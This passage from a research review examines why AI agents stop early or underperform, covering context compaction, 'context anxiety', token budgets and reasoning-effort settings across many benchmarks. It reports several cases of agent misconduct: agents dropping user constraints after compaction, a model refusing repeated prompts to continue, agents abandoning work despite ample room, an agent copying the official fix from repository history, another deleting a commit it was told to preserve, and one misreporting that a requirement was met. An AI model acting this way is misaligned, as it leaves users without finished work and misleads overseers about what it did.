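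The same researchers looked at 44 coding sessions with real users. Compaction dropped 6.2% of the users' requirements for what to build but 36.8% of their instructions about what to leave alone. This suggests that compaction is more likely to make an agent pursue its goal in a forbidden way than abandon the goal.

### When compaction leads to an early stop

An agent can keep its goal and still stop early if it misjudges its progress. Chen and colleagues tested this with 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts. They took a successful run, stopped it a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, and had a model compress the history to about a tenth of its length. The agent then continued from that point with the original instructions word for word. It could take no more actions than the successful run had needed from there.

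Agents finished an average of 56.7% of the tasks across the twelve models that wrote the summaries. They did best with summaries written by Claude Opus 5, finishing 68.5% of the tasks.

Some failed runs ended early, and others used up their actions. The summary had presented a tentative finding as settled in 56.7% of the runs that ended early, compared with 46.0% of those that used up their actions. Summaries that lost track of progress were also more common in the runs that ended early, at 55.2% compared with 44.6%. Agents were 18.2 percentage points more likely to repeat finished work when a summary left out critical information. These are associations within failed runs, and the differences between the groups are modest. The agents always had the original instructions, so missing instructions did not cause the early endings.

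The experiment probably exaggerates the harm of ordinary compaction. An agent that needed even one more action than the original run counted as a failure, so some of the decline may come from the tight cap. The histories were also short, averaging between 2,300 and 5,500 tokens for coding tasks, which left only a few hundred tokens for the summary.

Saved files reduced the damage from compaction. In coding runs, agents' success rate rose from 64.0% with early compaction to 86.1% with late compaction, because much of the work was already in the repository by then. With the files but no history or summary, they still finished 58% to 72% of the tasks. In web searches, where most findings existed only in the conversation, success fell from 52.9% with early compaction to 34.6% with late compaction.

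### Evidence that a full window is often not the cause

On long tasks with saved files, frequent compaction may do little harm. Salle and colleagues varied a harness's compaction threshold between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. The GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per run on average at 160,000 tokens, while they and Claude Opus 4.6 did so at most twice at 380,000. Scores for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed, but GPT-5.3-Codex's score for reproducing research papers rose from 0.38 at 160,000 tokens to about 0.60 at 260,000 and above.

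These results are better evidence about the quality of the work than about early stopping, because the scores include only runs that produced a valid submission. On the paper-reproduction tasks, whenever an agent sent a message without a tool call, the harness also sent a reply telling it to take the next step and that it had plenty of time left. Salle and colleagues used this setup because agents tend to stop early. If compaction made some agents more likely to quit, the harness would have hidden much of the effect.

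The best-known evidence against the idea that agents give up because their context window is full comes from an early 2025 study of models that companies have since replaced. Backlund and Petersson had agents run a simulated vending machine business. The agents could see only the last 30,000 tokens of their history, although they had tools for keeping notes. Across nine models, the correlation between the day a model's memory filled and the day it stopped selling, averaged over five runs, was only 0.167. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its memory filled, while Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped selling 24 days before its memory filled.

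This correlation depends heavily on one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, without which it would be about 0.81. A high correlation would not show that full memory causes breakdowns either, because an agent that sends fewer messages per simulated day will fill its memory on a later day and may also stop selling later. Sonnet's 51-day gap does not rule out forgetting, since a lost detail might matter only weeks later.

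Other findings from the experiment are harder to explain by forgetting. Two models stopped selling, on average, before their memory was full, and GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory than with a smaller one. The transcripts show a more direct cause. Agents often assumed that an order had arrived because its delivery date had come, then failed to restock the machine. In one run, this mistake led Claude 3.5 Sonnet to declare the business dead and refuse the harness's repeated prompts to continue, when waiting a few hours would have solved the problem.

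Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the later edition, which covers a full simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers and delayed deliveries. The main score is an average over five runs, so it cannot show whether breakdowns happen when the context window fills up.

Even where long runs fail more often, the length may be a result of the agent's problems rather than their cause. *Coherence Collapse* (2026) examined 914 coding runs that failed because of faulty edits. Agents had lost coherence in 63.7% of the longest quarter of runs and 21.7% of the shortest. Nearly all of the difference came from agents that made one confused attempt after another, which itself makes a run longer. Runs in which an agent spoiled an almost correct fix were about equally common at every length.

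## Agents that stop because they expect to run out

An agent can stop early or do less thorough work because the model thinks it is closer to its token limit than it is and expects to run out before it finishes. Developers informally call this behaviour context anxiety, though the name doesn't imply a feeling. Because the agent never reaches the limit, the log shows only an ordinary stop chosen by the model.

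### How a model learns its budget

A model has no access to the harness's settings. If nothing in the conversation mentions a limit, it can only estimate one from its training. An operator can state the limit in the instructions, but this gives the model only the total, and it still has to estimate how much it has used.

Anthropic's *Context windows* describes a live countdown that the company's API adds automatically for some models. The countdown gives the size of the context window at the start and reports the tokens used and remaining after each tool call, for example 35,000 used out of 200,000, with 165,000 remaining.

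Anthropic's newer models don't receive these messages. Developers can instead give them a task budget, a token allowance for everything the agent does in response to one user message. Anthropic's *Task budgets* explains that the model gets a running countdown of this allowance and uses it to pace itself.

| What the model receives | Claude models |
|---|---|
| The size of the window, and a count after each tool call | Haiku 4.5; Sonnet 4.5, 4.6 and 5 |
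| A countdown, but only if the developer sets a task budget | Opus 4.7 and later; Sonnet 5.5; Haiku 5.5; Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later versions |
| Neither | Opus 4.6 |

A task budget is advisory. Claude may exceed it to finish an action, and only the separate cap on response length cuts the model off. An agent that wraps up its work as the countdown nears zero is therefore doing what its operator asked, even though the budget would not have forced it to stop.

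Developers can make Claude stop too soon by setting a token budget far too small for the job, such as 20,000 tokens for several hours of coding. Anthropic warned in an earlier version of its documentation that Claude may then decline the task, drastically reduce its scope or stop early with a partial result. The current version omits this warning, and it is unclear whether the behaviour has changed.

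The other mistake is to count the same tokens twice. In Anthropic's example, an agent with a budget of 100,000 tokens has used 11,800 after two responses, which leaves 88,200. Suppose the developer's program reports that 88,200 remain but also resends the conversation that contains those 11,800 tokens. The server subtracts them again, and Claude receives a countdown of about 76,400. The error grows as the run goes on. By the time the agent has used 50,000 tokens, the countdown is at zero and half the budget is unused. Someone reading the log would see an agent that quit halfway for no apparent reason.

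### Claude Sonnet 4.5 near the end of its window

The best-known reports of context anxiety concern Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models with an automatic countdown. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports that when the company moved its coding agent, Devin, to this model, the model summarised its progress and hurried to wrap up its tasks as it approached what it took to be the end of its context window. Sometimes it took shortcuts or left work incomplete even though it had plenty of room. It also wrote more notes to itself when it had less room, and in some sessions it spent more tokens on summaries than on the problem.

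Instructions at the start of the conversation did not stop the early endings, so Cognition had to add reminders at both the beginning and the end of the prompt. It also found a simpler fix. Cognition switched on a version of the model with a one-million-token window but let it use only 200,000 tokens, and reported that the model then behaved normally. After 180,000 tokens, a countdown based on the ordinary window would have shown 20,000 left, while one based on the larger window would have shown 820,000, even though Devin's real limit was the same.

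This is the best evidence in the account that the expected limit caused the early stops. A long conversation can also make a model perform worse, but the trick didn't shorten the conversation. But Cognition doesn't report how many tasks went unfinished with and without the trick, so the size of the effect is unknown. Cognition also found that Sonnet 4.5 consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left and gave very precise wrong figures. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's documentation, according to which the API should have been supplying correct ones.

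Anthropic also saw agents stop early in its own work. It found that the problem could persist after compaction, so its engineers had the harness start a fresh agent with a written handover instead.

Later models seem to need less of this. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* gives the resets as an example of a workaround that can become outdated as models improve. Zapvol's *Managed Agents*, a second-hand summary, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 no longer showed the behaviour. But Opus 4.5 is not on Anthropic's current list of models with an automatic countdown. If it ran without one, the improvement might have come from the missing countdown rather than a better model.

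### Six models and the Tower of Hanoi

Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) tried to measure context anxiety directly in *Lost in Context*, a paper that appeared at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. They used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

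The puzzle is useful because the length of the shortest solution is known. To move *n* disks, the player moves the top *n* − 1 out of the way, moves the largest disk, then moves them back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so *n* disks take 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Three disks take 7 moves and twelve take 4,095.

Igbinedion and colleagues gave six models from 2025 the same puzzles and asked them to write out every move. These were single responses without tools, so the results apply to a model deciding whether to complete a long answer, not to an agent in the middle of a long run. Another language model then read each model's reasoning and counted remarks that the final answer would be too long or impractical to write out. The researchers attributed a failure to context anxiety if the reasoning contained such remarks, and to lack of capability otherwise.

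| Model | Failures attributed to context anxiety | Output cap, in tokens | Estimated length of a 12-disk answer, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% | 64,000 | 102,000 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% | 60,000 | 53,000 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% | 60,000 | 53,000 |
| o4-mini | 19.7% | 128,000 | 53,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% | 64,000 | 102,000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% | 65,536 | 53,000 |

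The paper also reports that models overestimated the tokens in their answers by about 24% when they made these remarks and underestimated them by 19% when they didn't. Accuracy was 15.3 percentage points lower with the remarks, after adjusting for the model and the number of disks. Correct answers with the remarks were about 2,300 tokens (54%) longer.

The main text reports 270 puzzles, with 30 for each size from 2 to 12 disks. The total is 270 rather than 330 because the researchers skipped 9 and 11 disks, as an appendix explains. Six models should therefore have produced 1,620 answers, of which 1,585 were usable. Several of the paper's accuracy figures are 98% or 99%, which is hard to explain because a single failure in 30 puzzles lowers accuracy to 96.7%, so the accuracies for individual sizes are best treated as approximate.

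### Whether the models really had enough room

The term "context anxiety" applies only when a model has enough tokens left to finish, and on the largest puzzles this was not always true. Igbinedion and colleagues say they chose puzzle sizes whose answers fit within every model's output cap. But they also estimate that Claude models need about 25 tokens per move, which puts a 12-disk answer at 102,000 tokens. Both Claude models had a cap of 64,000 tokens, so if Claude Sonnet 3.7 said it could not write out the answer, it was correct.

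Based on the paper's accuracy table, these puzzles account for about 35% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures, and the model refused nearly all of the hardest ones. If it mentioned length in every puzzle failure, excluding the puzzles would lower the headline share of failures attributed to context anxiety from 73% to about 59%.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the same cap and failed almost every 12-disk puzzle, but only 10.7% of all its failures came with a remark about length. It must usually have tried to write an answer that could not fit, or stopped without commenting on the length. Its low share is therefore no sign that it judged its budget well. (The accuracy table credits it with 2% success at this size, which should be impossible if the estimate of 25 tokens per move is right.)

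The other models were closer to their limits than the table suggests, because reasoning can count toward the same token limit as the answer, as it does in Anthropic's API. If it also did for DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, a 12-disk answer left them fewer than 7,000 tokens for reasoning.

### What the detector and the estimates measure

The detector looks for a stated reason for stopping, which may have little to do with why the model stopped. A remark that 4,095 moves would be impractical to list, for example, might reflect a guess about what the user wants to read. Some correct answers also included such remarks, so a remark doesn't mean that the model gave up. Failed attempts with such remarks used more tokens than failed attempts without them, which fits poorly with the paper's suggestion that models quit before making a genuine attempt.

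The detector is also noisy. Three people labelled 50 samples of reasoning and agreed only moderately, at 0.48 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A panel of six models agreed with the people at 0.42. Measured against the people's consensus, the panel flagged 21.2% of the samples that had no such remark and missed 20% of those that did. A model that never mentioned length could therefore show a rate of about 21%, and o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash are below that. This kind of error is too small to explain the high figures for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek R1.

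Igbinedion and colleagues argue that overestimating the length of an answer leads models to stop. But they collected the estimates afterwards, by giving each model its own finished answer and asking how many tokens it contained. This tests how well a model can count the tokens in a text, and it can't show what the model expected before it stopped. Stopping early could even cause the apparent overestimate. A model that wrote a shortened answer, with a note that the pattern continues, might give the length of the full solution.

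The accuracy gap is a correlation. The researchers compared attempts by the same model at the same number of disks, so harder puzzles can't explain both the remarks and the failures. But some attempts may go badly from the start, and a model that has lost its place after 300 moves may be more likely both to remark on the length and to get the answer wrong.

The paper also repeats the experiment with a different task, finding the shortest path through a grid. Answers that mentioned length were again less accurate. But the correct answers that mentioned length were shorter on this task and longer on the Tower of Hanoi, so the claim that context anxiety wastes tokens holds only for the Tower of Hanoi.

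### Training the remarks away

An intervention gives better evidence about causes than a correlation does. Igbinedion and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, on reasoning that had led to correct answers and didn't mention length. They used puzzles with even numbers of disks for training and odd numbers for testing. As a control, they trained another copy on correct reasoning with the remarks about length left in.

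| Disks | Rate of remarks, before → after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Accuracy of the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% → 2% | 96.7% | 96.7% | 93.3% |
| 5 | 28% → 12% | 76.7% | 83.3% | 46.7% |
| 7 | 63% → 34% | 3.3% | 6.7% | 0.0% |

The remarks became roughly half as common, so a model can make fewer of them without any increase in its size or budget. Accuracy hardly changed. If there were 30 puzzles of each size, the trained model solved two more than before at five disks and one more at seven. At seven disks, remarks fell by 29 percentage points and accuracy rose by about 3. Most of the attempts that no longer mentioned length still failed, which suggests that expecting to run out was seldom the only obstacle. The trained model often reasoned at great length, up to 38,000 tokens, and still got the answer wrong.

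The control did much worse than the filtered model at five disks, so removing the remarks from the training data mattered. It is unclear why training on correct reasoning made the control worse than the original model. The researchers also tested both trained models on small grids, which neither had seen in training. Accuracy rose from 3.3% to 30.0% for the filtered model and to 23.3% for the control, so most of the filtered model's gain came from training on correct reasoning of any kind.

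### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

The Tower of Hanoi had already caused an argument in 2025. *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple, reported that the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed on larger puzzles. The models also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached that size, although they had tokens to spare. The paper attributed this to a basic limit on the models' ability to reason. Critics blamed output limits, since no model could have written out the longest answers. Others replied that the collapse began on smaller puzzles, whose answers would have fitted within those limits.

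Simple arithmetic shows where each side has a point. The table assumes 10 tokens per move.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the answer alone |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

The critics are right that a cap of 64,000 tokens can explain failures on puzzles of 13 disks or more. At 15 disks, the full answer is five times as long as the cap allows, so a failure isn't evidence about reasoning. But the cap can't explain failures at eight disks, where the answer uses only 4% of the allowed tokens.

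Igbinedion and colleagues' results support the reply to the critics. The six models they tested solved between 22% and 61% of the puzzles at eight disks, and between 3% and 22% at ten. Even at 25 tokens per move, a ten-disk answer needs fewer than 26,000 tokens, well within every model's cap, so accuracy had mostly collapsed before the answers became too long to fit.

Ordinary slips could account for much of this. If a model got one move in 300 wrong at random, and a single wrong move spoiled the answer, it would solve 43% of eight-disk puzzles and 3% of ten-disk puzzles. Claude Sonnet 3.7 solved 41% and 8%. A model can therefore fail nearly all large puzzles even if it knows the method and never gives up.

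Token counts alone can't show why the reasoning shrinks. A model might write less because it expects the answer not to fit, because it judges the puzzle too hard to solve, or because it already has the method and skips steps it treats as unnecessary.

### Agents that expect to need too little

Most of the evidence on longer tasks points to the opposite error. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can tell how much more budget they need. The five models tested were GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B. The tasks were SWE-bench bug fixes, multi-step web-style searches, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and a simulated business in which the agent managed money, time and warehouse space.

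The researchers first recorded complete runs without enforcing a budget, then replayed each run to the same model one turn at a time. At every turn, the model received the history so far, the budget and a summary of what it had used. It had to either predict a range for the amount it still needed or declare that it could no longer finish within the budget.

The models' predicted ranges were often wrong. On SWE-bench, the share that contained the true figure went from 6.5% for Qwen3-235B to 44.3% for GPT-5.2 Instant. When the ranges missed, they were usually too low, in all 20 combinations of model and task and at every stage of the runs. Success rates on the tasks correlated only weakly with the quality of the predictions, at about 0.35.

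The models were slow to recognise failure too. In runs that eventually failed, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. That rate dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run. The scoring makes the models look somewhat slower than they were, because Lin and colleagues counted every turn of a failed run as one at which the model should have declared failure, and a run that went wrong at turn 30 may have been feasible at turn 5.

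This kind of optimism can make an agent look persistent. An agent that keeps working on a hopeless task might be strongly committed to its goal or might expect to finish soon, and its actions could be the same either way.

### How agents can err in both directions

These findings conflict less than they seem to. In *Lost in Context*, the overestimates came only from attempts in which the model mentioned length. The other attempts underestimated, as the agents in *BAGEN* did. An average over all runs would hide a minority of pessimistic attempts among mostly optimistic ones.

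The two studies also involved different quantities. The length of a finished list of moves is fixed, so a model can estimate it from a formula. The work needed to fix a bug depends on mistakes the model has not made yet. A model that plans for a smooth run will leave out failed tests and second attempts, and so underestimate the work.

Cognition's observation concerns a third quantity, the number of tokens the agent has left. An agent stops early if it expects to need more tokens than it believes it has, so it can underestimate its needs and still stop too soon. Suppose an agent needs 40,000 tokens and has 60,000. If it expects to need only 30,000 but believes it has 20,000, it will stop, though it would keep going if it had an accurate countdown. This agent underestimates both how many tokens the work needs, as in *BAGEN*, and how many it has left, as Cognition saw in Sonnet 4.5.

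### Stopping when the agent predicts failure

An agent's predictions can be useful to its operator even if they are often wrong. Lin and colleagues worked out what would have happened if a harness had ended each run the first time the model predicted that it could not finish.

| Model | Failed runs stopped early | Tokens saved on failed runs | False alarms, per turn of successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
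| GPT-5.2 Instant | 58% | 64.1% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% | 55.7% | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55% | 49.6% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 46% | 38.8% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 37% | 28.2% | 2.2% |

However, the overall success rate fell by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. For a model that solves half its tasks, a 4.2-point drop means losing about one success in twelve. That may be acceptable to an operator with a large bill, but it would be a poor trade where each success is valuable.

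The savings look surprisingly large for agents that recognise failure so late. The stopping rule probably explains part of this, because it ends a run at the first declaration of failure, even if that comes early and the model would have changed its prediction at the next turn. The savings were largest for SWE-bench and the simulated business, and close to zero for the searches, which usually ended before a warning could help.

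The figures come from replays, and a live version could do worse. Asking for a prediction at every turn uses tokens, and the savings don't account for them. The question could also change what the agent does next, as the wording of the choice did for Ramp's coding agent. A harness that asks at every turn whether the task is still possible might cause some of the early stops it is meant to predict.

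## Reasoning-effort settings and early stopping

An operator can also make an agent stop sooner by lowering its reasoning effort instead of setting a limit. Many current models have a setting for this, usually low, medium or high, which changes how much the model thinks and often how much work it does. On low effort, an agent may run fewer tests, try fewer alternatives and send its final message earlier. Because no cap was reached, the log records that the model ended the run.

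### What the setting changes

Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, compared effort settings across eight models and four benchmarks. Citing Anthropic's documentation, they explain that effort changes how much an agent plans and how many tools it calls, as well as how long it thinks. They also summarise how some developers build the setting:

| Model | How the setting works |
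|---|---|
| gpt-oss | The developer trains the model to follow effort keywords in its instructions |
| Qwen3 | The software interrupts the model's reasoning when a thinking budget runs out |
| DeepSeek-V4 | The developer trains specialist models with different penalties for length, then trains one model to imitate them |
| Kimi K3 | Training penalises runs that exceed a token budget for the problem |
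| Inkling | Training gives the model an effort number and charges it for each token |

Kimi K3's token budget in training covers tool-call arguments as well as reasoning. A final round of tests uses tokens just as extra thinking does, so a model penalized for both could learn to skip the tests and finish. When a model stops early at low effort, it may therefore be doing what its developer trained it to do.

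Unlike a token budget, an effort setting usually sets no limit at which the harness ends the run, and even Qwen3's budget cuts off only the thinking. Sun and colleagues found that effort behaves more like a multiplier. On Terminal-Bench tasks that a model solved at every level, raising effort from low to xhigh (extra high) multiplied the average cost by 2.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and by 3.0 for Claude Sonnet 5. An agent can still run for a hundred turns on low effort, and raising the effort can make it hit a cap that it would not have reached on low.

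The same level name does not mean the same thing in every model. Sun and colleagues could run GLM-5.2 only at high, at max or with reasoning off, while the GPT-5.6 models in the same study had five levels. Defaults also differ: unless the operator changes the setting, Claude Opus 5.5 runs at medium and Opus 5 runs at high. Comparing them at their defaults therefore means comparing two effort levels as well as two models.

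The same model at the same effort setting can reason much more in some harnesses than in others. In *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran Kimi K3 in several harnesses on the same tasks and at the same effort, and it produced more than four times as much reasoning in one harness as in another.

### Longer runs and more checking

Higher effort often makes runs longer. Sun and colleagues measured this on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software tasks that involve whole code repositories. On the tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every effort level, its average run grew from 14.7 model calls at low to 28.4 at xhigh, and the average cost rose from $0.27 to $1.24. The low-effort runs also solved these tasks, so stopping after about half as many calls did not mean the agent had given up.

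Some of the extra work is checking. The researchers had a model label what agents did in a sample of runs. On Terminal-Bench tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 passed at both its lowest and highest effort levels, the average number of verification steps rose from 6.6 to 12.3. On tasks it failed at both levels, the average rose from 4.3 to 5.5. On SWE-Bench Pro, all eight models checked more at higher effort, whether they passed or failed.

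More checking does not guarantee a better result, because the agent may check the wrong thing. In one Terminal-Bench task, GPT-5.6 Sol's highest-effort run reported that its output met a numerical requirement, but the output failed the benchmark's test, while the low-effort run passed. In another, GLM-5.2 had to remove secrets from a code repository. Its highest-effort run did more checking but also rewrote the repository's history, which deleted a commit it was supposed to preserve.

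High-effort agents also spent calls looking for the official fix. The SWE-Bench Pro repositories still contained the commit with that fix, and GPT-5.6 Sol read it in 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh. In one xhigh run, the agent repaired the code itself, then searched the history and found the official fix. It copied that fix over its own work, ran the tests and confirmed that the files matched before submitting. The run took 27 calls, compared with 15 when the same model solved the task with reasoning off.

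Sun and colleagues then removed the history and blocked most internet access. This changed the apparent benefit of effort:

| SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol | Low | Xhigh |
|---|---|---|
| Original repositories | 61.4% | 77.3% |
| Repositories without the official fix | 59.1% | 59.1% |

With only 44 tasks, these percentages are rough, but xhigh's advantage disappeared once the agent could no longer find the answer. The increase from 14.7 to 28.4 calls comes from the original repositories, where the agent probably made some of those calls while searching for the answer. Measuring persistence by run length would count them as extra effort on the task.

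Whether higher effort adds turns also depends on the task. Zeng and colleagues ran Kimi K3 at four levels, from reasoning off to max. On SWE-bench Verified, the average number of turns increased with effort. On τ²-bench, in which an agent handles requests from simulated airline and retail customers, it hardly changed, although the model wrote more tokens per turn. Reasoning increased most in verification on SWE-bench and in looking up information on τ²-bench. The turn counts probably differ because a coding agent can always run another test, while a customer's request needs a fairly fixed sequence of lookups and replies. The experiment covered only Kimi K3, the one model in the study that exposed its full reasoning, so other models may behave differently.

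### Runs with reasoning switched off

Agents sometimes run much longer with reasoning off than with it on, so the effort setting does not simply control how long an agent persists. Sun and colleagues found that, on tasks GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every effort level, it averaged 21.5 calls with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort. The runs without reasoning cost 4.6 times as much, mainly because of the extra re-reading.

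Kimi K3 behaved similarly. On SWE-bench Verified and the retail part of τ²-bench, Zeng and colleagues found that it wrote about twelve times as many tokens in responses and tool calls with reasoning off as with reasoning set to low. It also did more of its interpreting of tool results in the visible text. With reasoning off, a model seems to do some of its thinking in the conversation, which makes it look more active.

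This activity can be useful. On SWE-Bench Pro without the official fixes, Inkling solved 43.2% of tasks with reasoning off and 25.0% at low effort. On Terminal-Bench, it scored 42.7% with reasoning off and 31.5% at low. GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores in the Standard harness followed the same pattern. Other models did better at low than with reasoning off, so this is not a general rule. But the order of the effort labels is a poor guide to how long an agent will work or how well it will do.

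### Tasks lost at higher effort

Sun and colleagues found that agents often failed some tasks at higher effort that they had solved at lower effort. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks at high and 73 at xhigh, gaining five tasks and losing eight. On this benchmark, all eight models failed at least one task at their highest level that they had solved at their lowest.

The researchers ran each agentic task only once per setting, and chance alone can produce losses like these. If an agent has an 80% chance of solving a task at either level, the probability that it succeeds at the lower level and fails at the higher one is 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%. Across 89 tasks, the agent would appear to lose about 14 and gain about 14, even if effort had no real effect. GPT-5.6 Sol had eight losses and five gains, and a split at least that uneven would occur 58% of the time if losses and gains were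 equally likely.

Repeated runs reduce this problem but do not remove it. Sun and colleagues also analysed published results from DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long software tasks with four runs per setting. They counted a task as lost only if the agent solved it at least once at the lower effort level and failed all four times at the higher one. Claude Sonnet 5 still lost 12 tasks and gained 7 between high and xhigh. But if an agent has a 30% chance of solving a task on each run at either level, it has a 76% chance of at least one success in four runs and a 24% chance of none, so the task would look lost by chance in 18% of comparisons. The researchers describe the rate of reversals as comparable to chance, so their results do not establish that higher effort makes particular tasks harder to solve.

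Fixed limits may also explain some of the losses. Terminal-Bench used the same time limits at every effort level. On SWE-Bench Pro, a run that cost more than $5 counted as a failure even if its code passed the tests. The solved counts don't distinguish these cases from wrong answers.

Average success rates can also level off as effort increases. Across the benchmarks in the study by Zeng and colleagues, Kimi K3's success rate rose from 69.7% at low to 78.4% at high, then did not measurably improve at max. Of the extra tokens that max used, 81% went to tasks with the same outcome at both high and max, and only 12% went to tasks that failed at high but succeeded at max. On tasks solved at both levels, max cost 1.62 times as much as high.

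Models can nevertheless solve many of the tasks they fail at low effort. Sun and colleagues used their recorded runs to calculate what would happen if an operator started every task at the lowest level with reasoning on, checked the result, and retried failures from scratch at the highest. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate would be 88.6%, compared with 83.0% for a single attempt at xhigh, and the cost would be 17.4% lower. Part of the gain comes from having two attempts, but the higher effort on the retry also helps. On DeepSWE, two attempts at xhigh would solve 79.9% of tasks, low followed by xhigh 76.8%, and two attempts at low 59.6%. The method depends on a reliable outside check, which many operators don't have.

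When Sun and colleagues gave the models a task description and asked for the lowest reasoning-effort level they would need, the models' choices were not consistently better than random ones.

### Quitting at low effort

An effort setting can affect how an agent fails as well as how often. *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 28 tools with meaningless names, so they have to find out what each one does by trying it. Each episode has five tasks, with up to 100 actions per task. The agent can submit an answer, skip a task or end the episode. In a harder version, called drift, seven tool names change places between tasks.

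The researchers ran Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 at several effort levels, with 20 episodes for each version of the benchmark:

| Failed episodes, out of 20 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Low effort, stable names | 9, all by quitting | 3, all at the action limit |
| Low effort, drift | 18, all by quitting | 8, all at the action limit |
| High effort, stable names | 0 | 0 |
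| High effort, drift | 2 | 0 |

At low effort, Gemini 3.1 Pro quit in all 27 of its failed episodes, while Claude Sonnet 5 reached the action limit in all 11 of its failures. At high effort, Gemini completed 38 of 40 episodes under the same action limit, so it could probably have finished most of the episodes it quit at low effort. The counts don't show whether Gemini had concluded that those tasks were impossible, which would make these cases declared impossibility rather than abandonment.

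Sonnet, by contrast, had not been quitting at low effort. It improved with more effort because it searched less wastefully. In the drift version, its average number of calls per episode to tools it had already explored fell from 164.2 at low effort to 131.7 at high effort. Its low-effort failures don't show whether it would have solved the task, continued indefinitely or quit at action 110 if it had been allowed more actions.

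Low effort did not reduce the number of tokens used per solved task in this experiment. Gemini's number was nearly the same at every level, because its failed attempts used few tokens but still added to the total without solving any tasks. In the drift version, Sonnet used 13,274 tokens per solved task at low effort and 9,741 at medium.

In the benchmark's main results, which match Gemini's high-effort scores, Gemini ended only 37.5% of its failures by quitting and ran out of actions in the rest. These results include harder versions with random tool failures and short deadlines, so the effort setting alone does not explain the difference from low effort. When Toh and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a memory that carried notes over between tasks, the share of its failures that ended at the action limit fell from 49.3% to 17.1%, and the rest ended with the model quitting.

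### Running out of steps at high effort

*CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite problem. In its benchmark, an agent using a computer receives conflicting reports from other agents. One might say that a new software version is running well, while a screenshot of the monitoring page shows errors. The agent has to find out which is true, repair the problem and hand the work over properly. The benchmark contains 600 of these rounds. A reference solution takes about ten steps on average, and agents are told that they have 20.

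Gemini 3.5 Flash passed 13.5% of rounds at low effort, 3.2% at medium and 3.0% at high. At high effort, it reached the 20-step cap in 89.2% of all rounds, and it passed so few that about nine in ten of its failures must have ended at the cap. This model does not seem prone to quitting. In ScrambleToolBench's main results, all its failures came from running out of actions.

Lai and colleagues attribute the collapse to internal thinking crowding out tool actions. This can't be the whole explanation, because a step cap does not count thinking. They also describe repetitive tool calls, which would use up steps. More thinking may have led the model to repeat itself, but the pass rates and the cap rate alone do not establish this.

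The collapse was also unusual. Other models gained from higher effort or changed little:

| Pass rate in CLASHarness | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5% | 25.3% | 25.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.8% | 23.0% | 24.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13.8% | 17.0% | 20.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 20.5% | 21.5% | 20.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.3% | 9.8% | 12.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13.5% | 3.2% | 3.0% |

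Lai and colleagues also varied the step cap. Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 12.8% of rounds with the usual cap of 20 steps, 29.2% with 40 and 30.7% with 60, so raising the cap more than doubled its pass rate. Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 gained less than two percentage points from extra steps because they rarely needed more than 20.

GPT-6 Astra had the highest pass rate, 28.7% at high effort, and reached its limit in only 1% of rounds. It often ended a round on its own before finishing the handover, for example without releasing a file it had locked. Its runs averaged 26.1 steps, so it must have had a larger allowance than the models held to 20 steps, which may account for some of its lead.

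### Thinking while the clock runs

In most benchmarks, the environment stays still while a model thinks. *LOLPlay* (Yu, 2026) tests agents in League of Legends, a battle game that keeps running while they think. Each of the 36 tasks gives the agent 5 to 20 minutes and at most 100 responses to reach a goal, such as earning enough gold for an item or destroying a tower. The agent works from screenshots, so an enemy may have moved by the time it acts. Two experienced players completed every task under the same conditions.

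GPT-6 Astra did worse at high effort than at low:

| GPT-6 Astra in LOLPlay | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 25.0% | 25.0% | 16.7% |
| Average delay per response | 7.5 seconds | 8.4 seconds | 16.7 seconds |
| Average number of turns | 43.9 | 37.8 | 27.1 |

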